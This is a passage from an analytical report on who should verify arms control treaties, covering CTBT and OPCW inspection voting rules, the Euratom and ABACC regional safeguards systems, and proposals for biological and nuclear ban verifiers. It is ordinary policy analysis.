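The monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete. Its 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, 11 stations detect sound in the oceans, and 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories analyse the samples. About 90 per cent of the network was operating by 2023. The vibrations from a large mining blast can resemble those from a small nuclear test, so parties will also report chemical explosions equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, in advance if possible.

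All the data go to a centre in Vienna, and every member state has the same access to them, raw or processed. A government with no satellites and few seismologists can therefore examine the same evidence as a great power. This addresses a common complaint among states without nuclear weapons, that they must trust what powerful states tell them. The network also works without anyone making an accusation, whereas the OPCW depends on a suspicious party to direct it to an undeclared site.

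Seismic records can show that something exploded, but it may take inspectors on the ground to prove that it was nuclear. The test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) allows on-site inspections once it enters into force. A government with doubts can first ask the other government for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If it wants an inspection, it must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own national technical means, or both.

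The Director-General acknowledges the inspection request within two hours, informs the suspected state within six and circulates the request to all parties within 24. The suspected state has 72 hours to answer a request for clarification. The Executive Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request, and if it approves, the team must arrive within six days of the date the request was received. Speed matters because some of the radioactive gases that would prove a nuclear test decay within days or weeks.

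Up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They send the Council a progress report within 25 days of it approving the inspection, and the search continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. Inspectors need majority approval to drill for samples or to stay beyond 60 days. An extension can last up to 70 days, so an inspection could last 130 days in all.

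If the Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting government for the preparations, suspend that government's right to request inspections, or bar it from the Council for a time. The chemical treaty only requires its own Council to consider making an abusive requester pay.

### Two ways of counting votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless the treaty's council of governments votes to stop it, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires that treaty's council to vote in favour before an inspection can proceed.

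| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Council members** | 41 | 51 |
| **Question put to the vote** | Stop the inspection? | Allow the inspection? |
| **Votes needed** | 31 (three-quarters of 41 is 30.75) | 30 |
| **Time to decide** | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| **Result if too few members vote yes** | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| **Smallest group that can secure an inspection** | 11, by not voting to stop it | 30, by voting for it |
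| **Smallest group that can prevent one** | 31, by voting to stop it | 22, by not voting for it |

Suppose that a third of each council wants an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains to avoid offending anyone. In the OPCW, stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and only about 14 members vote to stop it, so it goes ahead. The test-ban council needs 30 votes to approve an inspection, and it doesn't take place because only 17 members vote for it. Abstentions therefore help the accuser in the OPCW and the accused in the test-ban council, which matters a great deal in diplomacy because many governments prefer not to take sides.

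Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on a requested inspection. If both sit on the OPCW's council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them refuse to stop it. On the test-ban council, 49 members can vote in the same situation, and 20 can block an inspection by withholding support. The chemical treaty also lets the OPCW's council stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, so a member can't properly vote against an inspection merely because it is inconvenient.

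A dedicated agency does not guarantee easy access. A request for a special inspection in Latin America needs a majority of OPANAL's five-member Council, which is three votes or 60 per cent. The test ban's global agency has a similar threshold of 59 per cent. Both rules are far more demanding than the OPCW's.

Even the OPCW's rule helps only if a government is willing to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. The accusing government has to make the request openly, and it may fear retaliation more than losing the vote. Voting rules can't remove that fear, but a network that collects evidence on every country can make the accusation easier to support.

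### What the Uppsala data can show

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament have built a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. It can be used to count how often governments have chosen each kind of inspector. Many of the agreements have no verification, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

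*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms, meaning treaty provisions for checking compliance, in 31 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. Of these mechanisms, 61 come from bilateral agreements, and in 58 of those the two parties inspect each other. The other 38 come from multilateral agreements. Parties inspect each other in 20 of the 38 (53 per cent), a body created by the treaty checks compliance in 10 (26 per cent), and an existing outside body does so in 8 (21 per cent).

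Governments have turned to independent inspectors in nearly half of the multilateral cases but in only 5 per cent of the bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as strong historical precedent for using independent inspectors in a large treaty. The precedent is not overwhelming, though, because inspection by the parties themselves remains the most common choice even among many states. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which set quotas for mutual inspections, shows that this can work for a few dozen states.

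Of the 21 mechanisms that rely on independent bodies, 9 (43 per cent) deal with challenge inspections, compared with 4 of the 78 party-on-party mechanisms (5 per cent). Negotiators seem to want a neutral inspector most when one government has accused another. Chennery and colleagues also found that independent inspectors tend to receive access to wider areas, while party-on-party inspectors look more closely at particular items. The INF Treaty is the extreme case of this closer inspection, with thirty American inspectors living beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watching every truck that left.

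All these numbers describe what treaties provide for, not what inspectors have done. A challenge procedure that no government has used counts the same as a monthly routine inspection. The 99 mechanisms also don't represent 99 separate decisions. Negotiators who have just created an agency will naturally give it several jobs, so a single choice can appear in the data many times. The number of treaties, 31, is a better guide to the number of independent choices, though it is slightly uncertain because Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties for the same 99 mechanisms.

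The data are almost no help in choosing between a regional and a global verifier. Chennery and colleagues do not name the bodies behind the eight delegated mechanisms, so readers can't tell how many belong to the IAEA and how many to regional organisations. With only 38 multilateral mechanisms, reclassifying one would change the result by nearly three percentage points. The category of treaty-created bodies has a similar problem, because its definition covers both OPANAL, which is regional, and the OPCW, which is global.

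Another reason for caution is that the work was done quickly. Both analyses came out of a two-day online event in April 2026 with more than 20 teams, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. They are useful first counts, and someone should now go through the mechanisms one by one.

Dedicated agencies can be common without being successful, and the findings of *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) are awkward for their supporters. The paper scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. The top three were START I at 58.69, New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74, all agreements between Washington and Moscow that relied on the two parties inspecting each other. *Trust but Quantify* concludes that multilateral agreements have weaker verification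 even when the weapons are equally dangerous. It attributes the strength of verification in the American–Soviet treaties to the two rivals having equal reason and ability to insist on it.

Their score favours those treaties to some extent, because it gives more weight to the depth of access than to the inspectors' independence. Other weights would change the ranking, and Wan and colleagues built a tool that lets users try them. Still, the result is a reason not to credit an agency with strength that comes from the bargain between governments. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers ranked fourth, with a score of 48.82. Its inspectors came from the IAEA, which suggests that an existing agency can carry out some of the strictest verification on record if a new agreement gives it the powers.

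### An agency for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no inspectorate, only a small support unit that the parties set up in 2006 within the UN's disarmament office. In December 2023 they resumed discussing whether to create a full organisation, and a year later they had two detailed proposals to consider. Walsh compared the proposals in *Trust & Verify* (2025), the bulletin of VERTIC, a London charity that specialises in treaty verification.

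The United States and ten co-sponsors, including Germany, Australia and Britain, proposed a Biological Weapons Convention Organisation with the same basic structure as the OPCW. Its secretariat would handle the parties' annual submissions, help them carry out the treaty, run a yearly programme of familiarisation visits and investigate alleged attacks. Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Security, also modelled closely on the OPCW, which would operate whatever verification measures the parties eventually agreed on.

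Governments disagreed about whom the agency should answer to and what it should do. Russia supported Kazakhstan's plan on condition that the agency reported to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Other delegations wanted it to report only to the treaty's parties. Iran also insisted on independence from the Security Council, and wanted to keep the existing support unit until the parties had concluded a binding protocol. The European Union argued that the agency's structure should depend on its tasks, and that the parties should discuss the agency and verification together. African states suggested an agency for cooperation and assistance, with a separate roster of experts on call for verification.

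The European Union has the stronger argument. The OPCW's authority comes from its detailed rules on declarations and access, so a new agency would not gain the same authority just by having a similar council, conference and Director-General. Familiarisation visits are much weaker than routine inspections, and under Kazakhstan's plan the agency could open with no verification work to do. Supporters of an early start can reply that a permanent staff would develop methods and maintain attention to the subject between the five-yearly review conferences. That is a reasonable argument for a secretariat, but it supports a verification agency only once governments agree on what inspectors may see.

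### Could an existing agency do the work?

None of the proposals for verifying a ban on biological weapons would give the task to another treaty's inspectors. Nuclear disarmament is different because the IAEA has inspected nuclear materials for decades. The debate is over whether the parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons should choose the IAEA or a new body as the treaty's "competent international authority".

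Shea (2020), in *On Creating the TPNW Verification System*, argues for a new agency. Shea, who worked in the IAEA's safeguards department for more than 24 years, concedes that the IAEA could in principle carry out every technical task, that it has a good reputation, and that using it would be cheaper and faster than starting again. Shea's main objection is that the IAEA's Board and General Conference include governments that reject the prohibition treaty, and these governments would have a say in how inspectors verified it. Disarmament would also compete for attention with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, all of which the IAEA promotes or supports.

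Shea also worries about damage to the IAEA. Its safeguards depend on broad agreement among its members, including the nuclear-armed states, that no more countries should get the bomb. A fight over disarmament could weaken that agreement. Military officers would become involved in an organisation that has worked through diplomats and scientists, and each nuclear-armed state would demand special equipment to protect its secrets from spies.

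Another of Shea's reasons for a new agency is less convincing. IAEA safeguards don't provide for challenge inspections, and Shea expects that adding them would be difficult. But a new agency would also get its powers from a new agreement, and governments could write the same powers into an agreement with the IAEA, if the IAEA accepted the work. The African zone treaty, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, is a precedent.

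In Shea's plan, a new International Nuclear Disarmament Agency would verify reductions in weapons, search for hidden warheads and oversee the closure of key weapons facilities. The IAEA would take charge of the plutonium and uranium recovered from dismantled warheads and watch for undeclared nuclear material. The two would work together to detect secret weapons factories and to convert old ones to peaceful use. This division is sensible in principle, but each agency might hold only part of the evidence for a secret factory, so they would need firm rules for sharing it.

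Patton and colleagues also want a new body, and they give more weight to what the IAEA can't yet do. It designed its methods for civilian plants, has no systematic procedures for military sites and can't directly handle secret weapons information. In the past, it has given such information only to inspectors from the five recognised nuclear powers. If North Korea or Pakistan joined the prohibition treaty first, the most sensitive part of verification would depend on inspectors from five states that had not joined. Euratom and the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil wouldn't solve this problem, since they too concentrate on civilian material. The test-ban organisation could help verify the closure of test sites.

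A new agency wouldn't solve the secrecy problem. A nuclear-armed state would be no more willing to show warhead designs to a new agency's staff, and the parties would have good reason not to spread such knowledge. Either agency would need the technical work that Patton and colleagues point to, including equipment that measures a secret object but prevents the release of the measurement.

Patton and colleagues differ from Shea mainly on timing. Shea wanted the parties to settle the verification system early, partly because nuclear-armed states might look more favourably on the treaty once they could see how it would work. Patton and colleagues would begin with a support unit of a few people and a board of scientific advisers. The parties would create a verification organisation only when a nuclear-armed state decided to join, and would make it permanent after that state had disarmed. They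 would therefore avoid paying inspectors before there was anything to inspect. But the agency would have to hire its experts in a hurry, under the same pressure that led UNSCOM to rely on governments for its staff. The advisers' early work should help, but they would meet only once a year and could not replace trained inspectors.

Speed is one of the better arguments for using an existing agency. In April 1970, soon after the NPT entered into force, the IAEA's Board set up a committee to write the treaty's safeguards, and it had a standard agreement by March 1971. The IAEA could work this quickly because it already had staff, a legal identity and more than a decade of experience. The prohibition treaty's parties could have the same advantages if they accepted the IAEA's governing bodies as well as its inspectors.

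The case for a new agency is strongest where no competent inspectorate exists, as with chemical weapons in 1993, or where the states that control the existing one oppose the treaty. It is weaker where the new work largely overlaps with existing inspections. The test-ban treaty's work overlapped only partly, so its negotiators created an independent organisation and instructed it to use existing expertise and facilities through agreements with bodies such as the IAEA. Seismology was new work, but others already analysed radioactive samples, and the treaty allows the new organisation to seek help with that analysis.

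## The case for a regional inspectorate working with a global agency

Governments can use a regional inspectorate and a global one together. In the European Union, and in Argentina and Brazil, regional inspectors and IAEA inspectors visit many of the same nuclear plants, often together. They divide the work and share equipment, but each organisation reaches its own conclusions.

Carlson makes the fullest case for this arrangement in his study of a possible Middle East zone, which would cover the 22 members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel. He would give the IAEA the central role because it has decades of experience and already has safeguards agreements with nearly all of these states. Regional inspectors would work alongside it and inspect each other's countries.

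Carlson expects mutual inspection to build trust between governments that trust each other very little. The region would also train its own specialists, and the IAEA would get help with its heavy workload. He hopes the cooperation might spread to other subjects, as he thinks it did in Europe.

Two inspectorates can also offset each other's weaknesses. Neighbours might cover for each other or make accusations out of spite, and the IAEA's separate conclusion gives outsiders some protection against both. A government that distrusts a global agency can send its own people into its rival's plants through the regional inspectorate. Europe and South America have each tried a version of this arrangement, and Carlson borrows from both.

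### Euratom

The treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1957, the year the IAEA opened, and took effect in 1958. According to IEU Monitoring (2025), a news service on EU affairs, it obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ensure that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from its intended use. Euratom's inspectors are therefore EU officials, and they deal directly with the companies and laboratories that hold the material. Most member states have no safeguards authority of their own because Euratom does that job.

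Verification begins with what the operator of a plant tells the European Commission. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) requires operators to declare the basic technical characteristics of an installation and any later changes. They must also describe the site, submit a programme of activities and keep accounts of their nuclear material. The Commission can add provisions for a particular installation.

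Euratom inspectors have wider rights of access than the IAEA has in a routine inspection. They can go anywhere at any time, see all data and speak to anyone who works with the materials, equipment or installations under safeguards, as far as they need to to check compliance. The IAEA's statute contains a similar right, but Carlson notes that the comprehensive safeguards agreements do not include it.

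Euratom's safeguards also cover more of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium ore to waste. The IAEA's do not apply to ore and are lighter on mining and waste, even in states with an Additional Protocol. Under the Euratom Treaty, enriched uranium, plutonium and other "special fissile materials" belong to the Community rather than to individual states. Carlson does not count ownership as a safeguards measure in itself, but he thinks it strengthens Euratom's claim to full information about who holds the material and how they use it.

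Euratom's most unusual practice is to let inspectors work in their own countries, which other governments attacked in the 1960s and 1970s as "self-inspection". Euratom reasons that inspectors do better in their own language and in a culture they know. The IAEA avoids sending inspectors to their home states because their governments might put pressure on them. Euratom believes this risk is small for its own inspectors, who have permanent careers there, while IAEA inspectors are on fixed-term contracts. A permanent career makes inspectors less dependent on finding their next job at home, though it can't remove all loyalty to their country.

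According to Carlson, Euratom carries out about 1,200 inspections a year, more than half of them jointly with the IAEA. That figure dates from the mid-2010s, when Britain was still a member, and may well have changed. One reason the two agencies don't always inspect together is that Euratom inspects every civilian nuclear facility in France, a recognised nuclear power, while the IAEA inspects only the few it has selected under France's voluntary agreement.

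The agencies also began with different aims. Euratom's founders mainly wanted to know whether material was being used as its holder had declared. A member could even move material from civilian to military use if it declared the change, and the founders expected politicians to deal with the consequences. The IAEA put more weight on timely detection and scheduled its inspections accordingly. Their procedures have since converged, but the early difference shows a risk in giving a new treaty to an existing regional body, whose mandate may permit activities that the treaty bans.

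Euratom and the IAEA call their present arrangement a partnership. They inspect jointly where they can, share the cost of equipment, split the tasks and exchange results. The IAEA also makes its own unannounced and short-notice visits. To offset the extra work, it cuts back its presence at some regular inspections and uses Euratom's findings instead. The agencies still draw separate conclusions, with Euratom judging whether individual operators have accounted for their material and the IAEA judging whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement.

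### Argentina and Brazil

In the early 1990s, neither Argentina nor Brazil would join the NPT, and each distrusted the other's nuclear programme. In July 1991 they signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify it. The agreement entered into force on 12 December 1991, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

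The next day the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that opened all nuclear material in both countries to IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's fact sheet on Argentina, updated in March 2026, lists the agreement as in force since 4 March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both had accepted comprehensive inspection by a global agency before they joined the treaty.

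The arrangement between Argentina and Brazil is better evidence for regional verification than anything in the nuclear-weapon-free zones, because the two countries agreed to let each other's specialists into their plants, including the ones that enrich uranium.

Argentina and Brazil designed ABACC to represent both countries equally at every level. Its governing Commission has four members, two from each country, and its Secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary swap roles every year. The governments nominate the inspectors and the Commission appoints them. Argentines inspect in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina.

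ABACC's inspectors work part-time. In 2024 it had 100 on its list, all with regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and called on 55 of them for a total of 543 inspector-days of inspections and design checks, or about ten days each. ABACC considers their regular jobs an advantage, because people who work in a nuclear plant know what to look for in one. But they have less practice as inspectors than full-time staff would, so ABACC trains them regularly and gave courses or workshops to 51 people that year.

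In 2024 ABACC inspectors covered about 75 facilities. They carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. The two countries' nuclear material came to 4,655 "significant quantities", a unit based on roughly how much material could make one bomb. Marzo (2025), who headed the Secretariat in 2024, says ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections since it began, most of them with the IAEA. On an average day, three or four ABACC inspectors are on a mission.

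Marzo describes ABACC as independent of both governments, and legally it is, but its founders gave the two governments equal numbers of seats on the Commission and the right to nominate every inspector. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want the IAEA's opinion as well. The four-party agreement requires ABACC and the IAEA to use compatible criteria and draw independent conclusions.

ABACC verifies the nuclear material that Argentina and Brazil report, but Carlson explains that it has no authority to verify that there is no undeclared material or activity. If either country built a secret enrichment plant, the IAEA or foreign intelligence services would have to find it.

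### One inspection under each system

Suppose a fuel plant in Germany is due for inspection. The company has already declared the plant's design and planned activities to the European Commission. A Euratom inspector, who may be German, arrives with a non-German inspector from the IAEA. They divide the work. One might go through the accounts while the other measures uranium in the storage drums, using equipment that both agencies helped pay for. Afterwards they share the results.

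Euratom then decides whether the company has accounted for its material. The IAEA combines the same measurements with what it knows about the rest of Germany to reach a conclusion about the country as a whole. If Euratom had gone alone, the IAEA could still have used its findings, but it would have had to decide how much to rely on them.

Inspecting a similar plant in Brazil involves more people. ABACC's Secretariat in Rio de Janeiro calls in Argentine inspectors from their regular jobs. At the plant, they meet IAEA inspectors and officials from Brazil's nuclear authority, and the ABACC inspectors coordinate the visit. ABACC and the IAEA jointly audit the plant's records using software that ABACC developed. The inspectors measure material with portable instruments, check seals and cameras, and may take samples for laboratories in ABACC's network to analyse. Afterwards, the Secretariat assesses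 whether Brazil has kept its agreement with Argentina, and the IAEA separately assesses whether Brazil has kept the four-party agreement.

| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| **Who represents the region** | Full-time EU officials, who may inspect at home | Part-time inspectors from the other country |
| **Who else goes on a joint inspection** | IAEA inspectors | IAEA inspectors and the national authority |
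| **Who measures** | Euratom and the IAEA, which split tasks and share results | ABACC and the IAEA, which share equipment and audit records together |
| **What the regional body concludes** | Whether operators have accounted for their material | Whether both countries have kept their bilateral agreement |
| **What the IAEA concludes** | Whether each state has kept its safeguards agreement | Whether each state has kept the four-party agreement |

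Regional staff are especially useful when a job takes months. Between April and September 2024, the operator of Brazil's Angra 2 reactor moved used fuel into a dry store. ABACC kept inspectors at the site almost continuously to verify that none went missing, supported by unattended monitoring equipment. Inspections in Brazil took 387 inspector-days that year, compared with 156 in Argentina. A global agency would find it harder to spare so many people for one reactor.

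### What Carlson would build in the Middle East

Carlson would copy mutual inspection from ABACC and the inspectors' rights of access from Euratom. He sees advantages in Euratom's supranational model, above all its independence from national governments, but thinks it needs far more political integration than the Middle East has. Under his plan each state would keep a national safeguards authority, which would help it train specialists and develop a habit of careful accounting. He accepts that this arrangement may be more complicated to run, since the regional body would have to work with every national authority as well as the IAEA.

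Carlson would send inspectors, where practicable, to the countries that most worry the inspectors' own governments. A Saudi inspector would learn more of value to Riyadh in Iran than in Morocco. But many governments in the region have no diplomatic relations with each other, and assigning inspectors only by rivalry could leave some states with many inspections and others with hardly any. Carlson would therefore balance rivalry against equal treatment and the need to give every country's inspectors some experience.

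The number of states makes assigning inspectors much harder than it was in South America. ABACC has to manage only the relationship between Argentina and Brazil. Twenty-four states form 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2), and a regional secretariat would have to choose among them every time it put together a team. Deciding which inspectors go to which country would remain political even under a common inspectorate.

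Carlson also wants the same IAEA safeguards throughout the zone, with an Additional Protocol in every state. When he wrote, the 23 states other than Israel had nine combinations of safeguards agreements and protocols, and only ten had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Without a common standard, some governments would admit inspectors to far more places than their rivals would.

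Under Carlson's plan, the regional organisation would carry out inspections, but the IAEA would decide whether a state had kept its safeguards agreement, since two parallel procedures could cause confusion. The regional organisation would decide only on matters outside safeguards, such as whether a state had let an ally station nuclear weapons on its territory. Regional inspectors who thought the IAEA had missed something would therefore have to persuade the IAEA, or get their governments to raise the matter on its Board.

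A state that suspects a violation could start an inspection itself. Carlson prefers the chemical weapons treaty's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. As an alternative, he suggests that the IAEA and the regional inspectorate agree in advance to inspect when a party asks, with some safeguard against frivolous requests. That would address a weakness in the African treaty, which allows the IAEA to refuse a request.

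If the region also set up inspections for chemical and biological weapons, Carlson would want the teams to include or consult specialists in all three fields. A nuclear inspector who sees equipment for making nerve agent should know to report it.

His plan would need a professional inspectorate that does not exist, and he expects recruitment and training to take considerable time, with help from the EU and the IAEA. Participants at a 2014 conference hosted by Wilton Park, a British government agency, set a harder condition. The agency's *WMD Verification* (2014) reports that a single regional system for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would require full endorsement of all existing verification regimes, as well as confidence-building measures beforehand. The region does not meet the endorsement requirement because Israel remains outside the NPT.

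Carlson is less strict about the order. He thinks negotiating the details and then developing the inspections together can create confidence. ABACC's history partly supports this, because it began work before either Argentina or Brazil had joined the NPT. But those two countries were a much easier case. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, points out that their rivalry never became an arms race and that they had cooperated on nuclear matters for decades. Mutual inspection strengthened a relationship that was already improving, and nobody has yet shown that it can start such an improvement between governments that do not recognise each other.

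### Duplication and coordination

One objection is that the two inspectorates duplicate each other's work. Both count the same drums and read the same ledgers, and Carlson concedes that a regional inspectorate would cost its members more than leaving all verification to the IAEA.

Sharing equipment and findings reduces the waste. ABACC and the IAEA use common equipment under agreed procedures, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras installed in Argentina and Brazil. In Europe, the IAEA saves effort at regular inspections by using Euratom's findings in place of some of its own work.

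Some duplication has to remain, though. If the IAEA accepted every regional measurement without checking, its conclusion would no longer be independent. Each agency needs enough access, staff and raw data to disagree with the other. How much they need probably depends on how far outsiders trust the regional body, so a new inspectorate in a tense region would save the IAEA less work at first than Euratom does now.

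Coordination also takes time. In 2024 ABACC held 28 technical meetings with the IAEA, some of which included the national authorities, or one meeting for every four inspections. That count excludes the yearly sessions of the committees that oversee the four-party agreement. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists 29 technical meetings with the IAEA in 2023 and another seven with the national authorities alone.

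This system can be slow to adopt new methods. Inspectors at an enrichment plant need samples of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the plant processes. ABACC developed a way to collect the uranium on alumina pellets instead of taking away the gas, and had published it by 2007. Its inspectors first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024, when ABACC and the IAEA were still discussing what the IAEA needed to approve it for routine use. Laboratories had to test the method in the meantime, so coordination between the two agencies doesn't explain the whole delay.

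Europe's rules have also become dated between revisions. The European Commission (2025) reports that its evaluation found the 2005 safeguards regulation successful but gradually less effective, mostly because nuclear technology and the industry had changed. The replacement the Commission proposed in December 2023 took effect on 6 July 2025. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2025), the Commission promised to consult member states and others before each change to the guidelines that go with the new rules.

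Supporters of joint systems can fairly reply that a year and a half is quick by the standards of global arms control. The IAEA's model for the Additional Protocol has not changed since 1997, and Carlson recalls that a few states blocked any provision for tritium, a gas used in many nuclear weapons. A region that wants stricter rules can adopt them without persuading the whole world. The agencies can spend months agreeing on procedures, but their inspectors can still arrive at a plant without warning. ABACC told the IAEA that its inspectors had made 15 unannounced inspections in 2023, and they made 17 in 2024.

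Another weakness of regional inspectorates is that a member can leave. Britain left Euratom along with the EU and had to run its own safeguards system. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation carried out 20 on-site inspections in the year covered by its *Safeguards annual report 2025* (2025). Britain still has obligations to the IAEA because these did not depend on membership of a European body. If a less trusted country left, that continuity would be one of the best reasons to have a global partner.

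### The dispute over the Additional Protocol

A regional inspectorate might also help a government resist wider access. Argentina and Brazil are the usual example, because they accept frequent inspections from two agencies but have not accepted the Additional Protocol. Of the 63 states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements and significant nuclear activities in September 2020, 54 had a protocol in force. Carlson listed Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela as the five that had not even negotiated one.

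ABACC cannot look for undeclared activity in Argentina or Brazil. Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA cannot draw its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in either country remains in peaceful use. The two agencies can therefore measure the same declared uranium carefully and still leave largely open whether either country has a hidden plant.

Carlson rejects the view that the Additional Protocol is optional. He concludes that a central promise of the NPT depends on it, because the IAEA cannot confirm that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material without a protocol in force. The EU took a similar position at the IAEA's Board in 2026. Its statement, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, described a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol as the current standard under the NPT. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks governments'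 positions on nuclear disarmament, urges Argentina to bring a protocol into force.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, many South American governments hesitate to take on more obligations because the nuclear-armed powers have made so little progress on disarmament. That objection has little to do with ABACC. Brazil pays particular attention to what the United States does. The Carnegie Endowment also sees almost no reason for any South American country to seek nuclear weapons, after decades of peace and nuclear cooperation. Carlson answers that holding out over disarmament undermines the NPT and the IAEA's safeguards.

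The complaint about disarmament is fair, but it does not help an inspector find a hidden plant. A state's low motivation to cheat is better evidence of compliance, though a new government may have more reason to cheat, and verification exists partly to guard against that.

The refusal is still hard to blame on the regional inspectorate. Egypt and Syria have no equivalent of ABACC, and they have not accepted the protocol either. In the EU, the IAEA uses the protocol's wider access alongside Euratom's inspections, so the protocol can coexist with a regional inspectorate. ABACC may make refusal easier to defend, since its members can point to more than a hundred inspections a year, but they might well have refused without it.

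To prevent the problem in the Middle East, Carlson would make an Additional Protocol compulsory under the zone treaty, as the Central Asian states did. The negotiators of the four-party agreement did not have that option because they signed it in 1991, six years before the IAEA's Board approved the model protocol.

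## Whether a verifier will find against its own members

The governments that pay a treaty's inspectors and vote on their reports are also the ones being inspected. This conflict of interest is the main point of disagreement over who should verify a treaty. Critics of regional organisations doubt that a small group of neighbours will ever condemn one of its own, while critics of global agencies think the great powers will use their influence to protect themselves and their allies.

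### Principals and agents

Delegation theory, also called principal–agent theory, describes what happens when one party (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act for it, as governments do when they set up a verifier. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the work than the principal, so it won't always do what the principal wants. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, Findlay (2020) applies the theory to the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban organisation, and argues that such agents tend to gain independence as governments come to rely on their expertise.

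The governments a verifier answers to also want different things from it, since each would like strict inspection of its rivals and lenient inspection of itself and its allies. The main danger is then that the verifier favours one government because that government supplies much of its money or can end its director's career.

In 2002 the OPCW's members removed its first Director-General, José Bustani, a year into his second term, after a campaign by the United States, the largest contributor to the budget. An international labour tribunal later ruled in his favour. Findlay leaves open whether the dismissal was political interference or a fair response to incompetence, but he concludes that a secretariat must not lose the complete confidence of a major power.

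Secretariats have some protection against pressure from their members. Their staff swear to serve the organisation and not their home countries, and pressure from rival governments can cancel out. When Hans Blix ran the IAEA, Iraq complained that he was too hard on it, and the United States complained that he was too soft.

The governing body, which makes the compliance finding, has no such protection because its members are governments. Findlay compares its proceedings to an impeachment, which uses the language of a court but is political. India was usually lenient towards Iran at the IAEA's Board, but began voting against it in 2005, while seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States. India was helping to judge compliance with the NPT, a treaty it has always refused to join.

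In theory, regional and global verifiers have different weaknesses. In a small regional body, each member has a large share of the votes, and a government that accuses its neighbour today may need that neighbour's vote tomorrow. ABACC is the extreme case, since neither Argentina nor Brazil can outvote the other on its Commission. A global agency has dozens of members with no particular tie to the accused, so an ordinary state will find it harder to get them to stay silent. A great power has more influence there, through its money and its allies.

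The number of members in a regional verifier may matter less than whether they want violations found. Argentina and Brazil each wanted to know what the other was doing, so both had a reason to complain if ABACC, their joint inspection agency, missed something. A larger group of friendly governments might do worse if they all preferred to avoid a scandal.

### The self-inspection dispute

While governments were negotiating the NPT in the 1960s, the Soviet Union argued that relying on Euratom's inspectors would amount to self-inspection, because West Germany's own allies would be vouching for it. Euratom inspectors already visited plants in the five member states without nuclear weapons, and those states did not want a second set of inspectors. Early American proposals would have let them rely on Euratom. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on safeguards, so in August 1967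 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty with that article left blank.

The final text settled on agreements with the IAEA, which states could conclude together. The IAEA, Euratom and seven of Euratom's members signed one in April 1973. The agreement kept Euratom's inspections and required the IAEA to take account of how effective they were. But the IAEA also had to verify Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. Its Board, where the Soviet Union had a seat, could report to the UN if the IAEA was unable to verify that nobody had diverted material. Euratom's critics therefore no longer had to trust its judgement of its own members.

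Euratom's history suggests that they had some reason to worry. In November 1968 about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate left Antwerp by ship for Genoa and never arrived. Most accounts conclude that it went to Israel. Euratom discovered the diversion too late to stop it and made no public finding. The public learned of the loss only in 1977.

Euratom's later record is better. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months after enriched uranium left its plant for the United States without being declared. In 2004 the Commission formally directed Britain to produce a plan to account for nuclear material in an old storage pond at Sellafield. So a regional verifier can act against one of its largest members. But poor accounting at a known plant is much easier to condemn than a secret weapons programme, which Euratom has never had to rule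 on.

### Regional verifiers without a global partner

The Western European Union, a defence pact of seven states, relied on regional verification alone. Under agreements signed in 1954, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. An Agency for the Control of Armaments was to check that it kept this promise, and to check the members' stocks of arms on the European mainland. If another member began producing nuclear weapons there, the union's Council was to set a limit on that member's stocks by majority vote.

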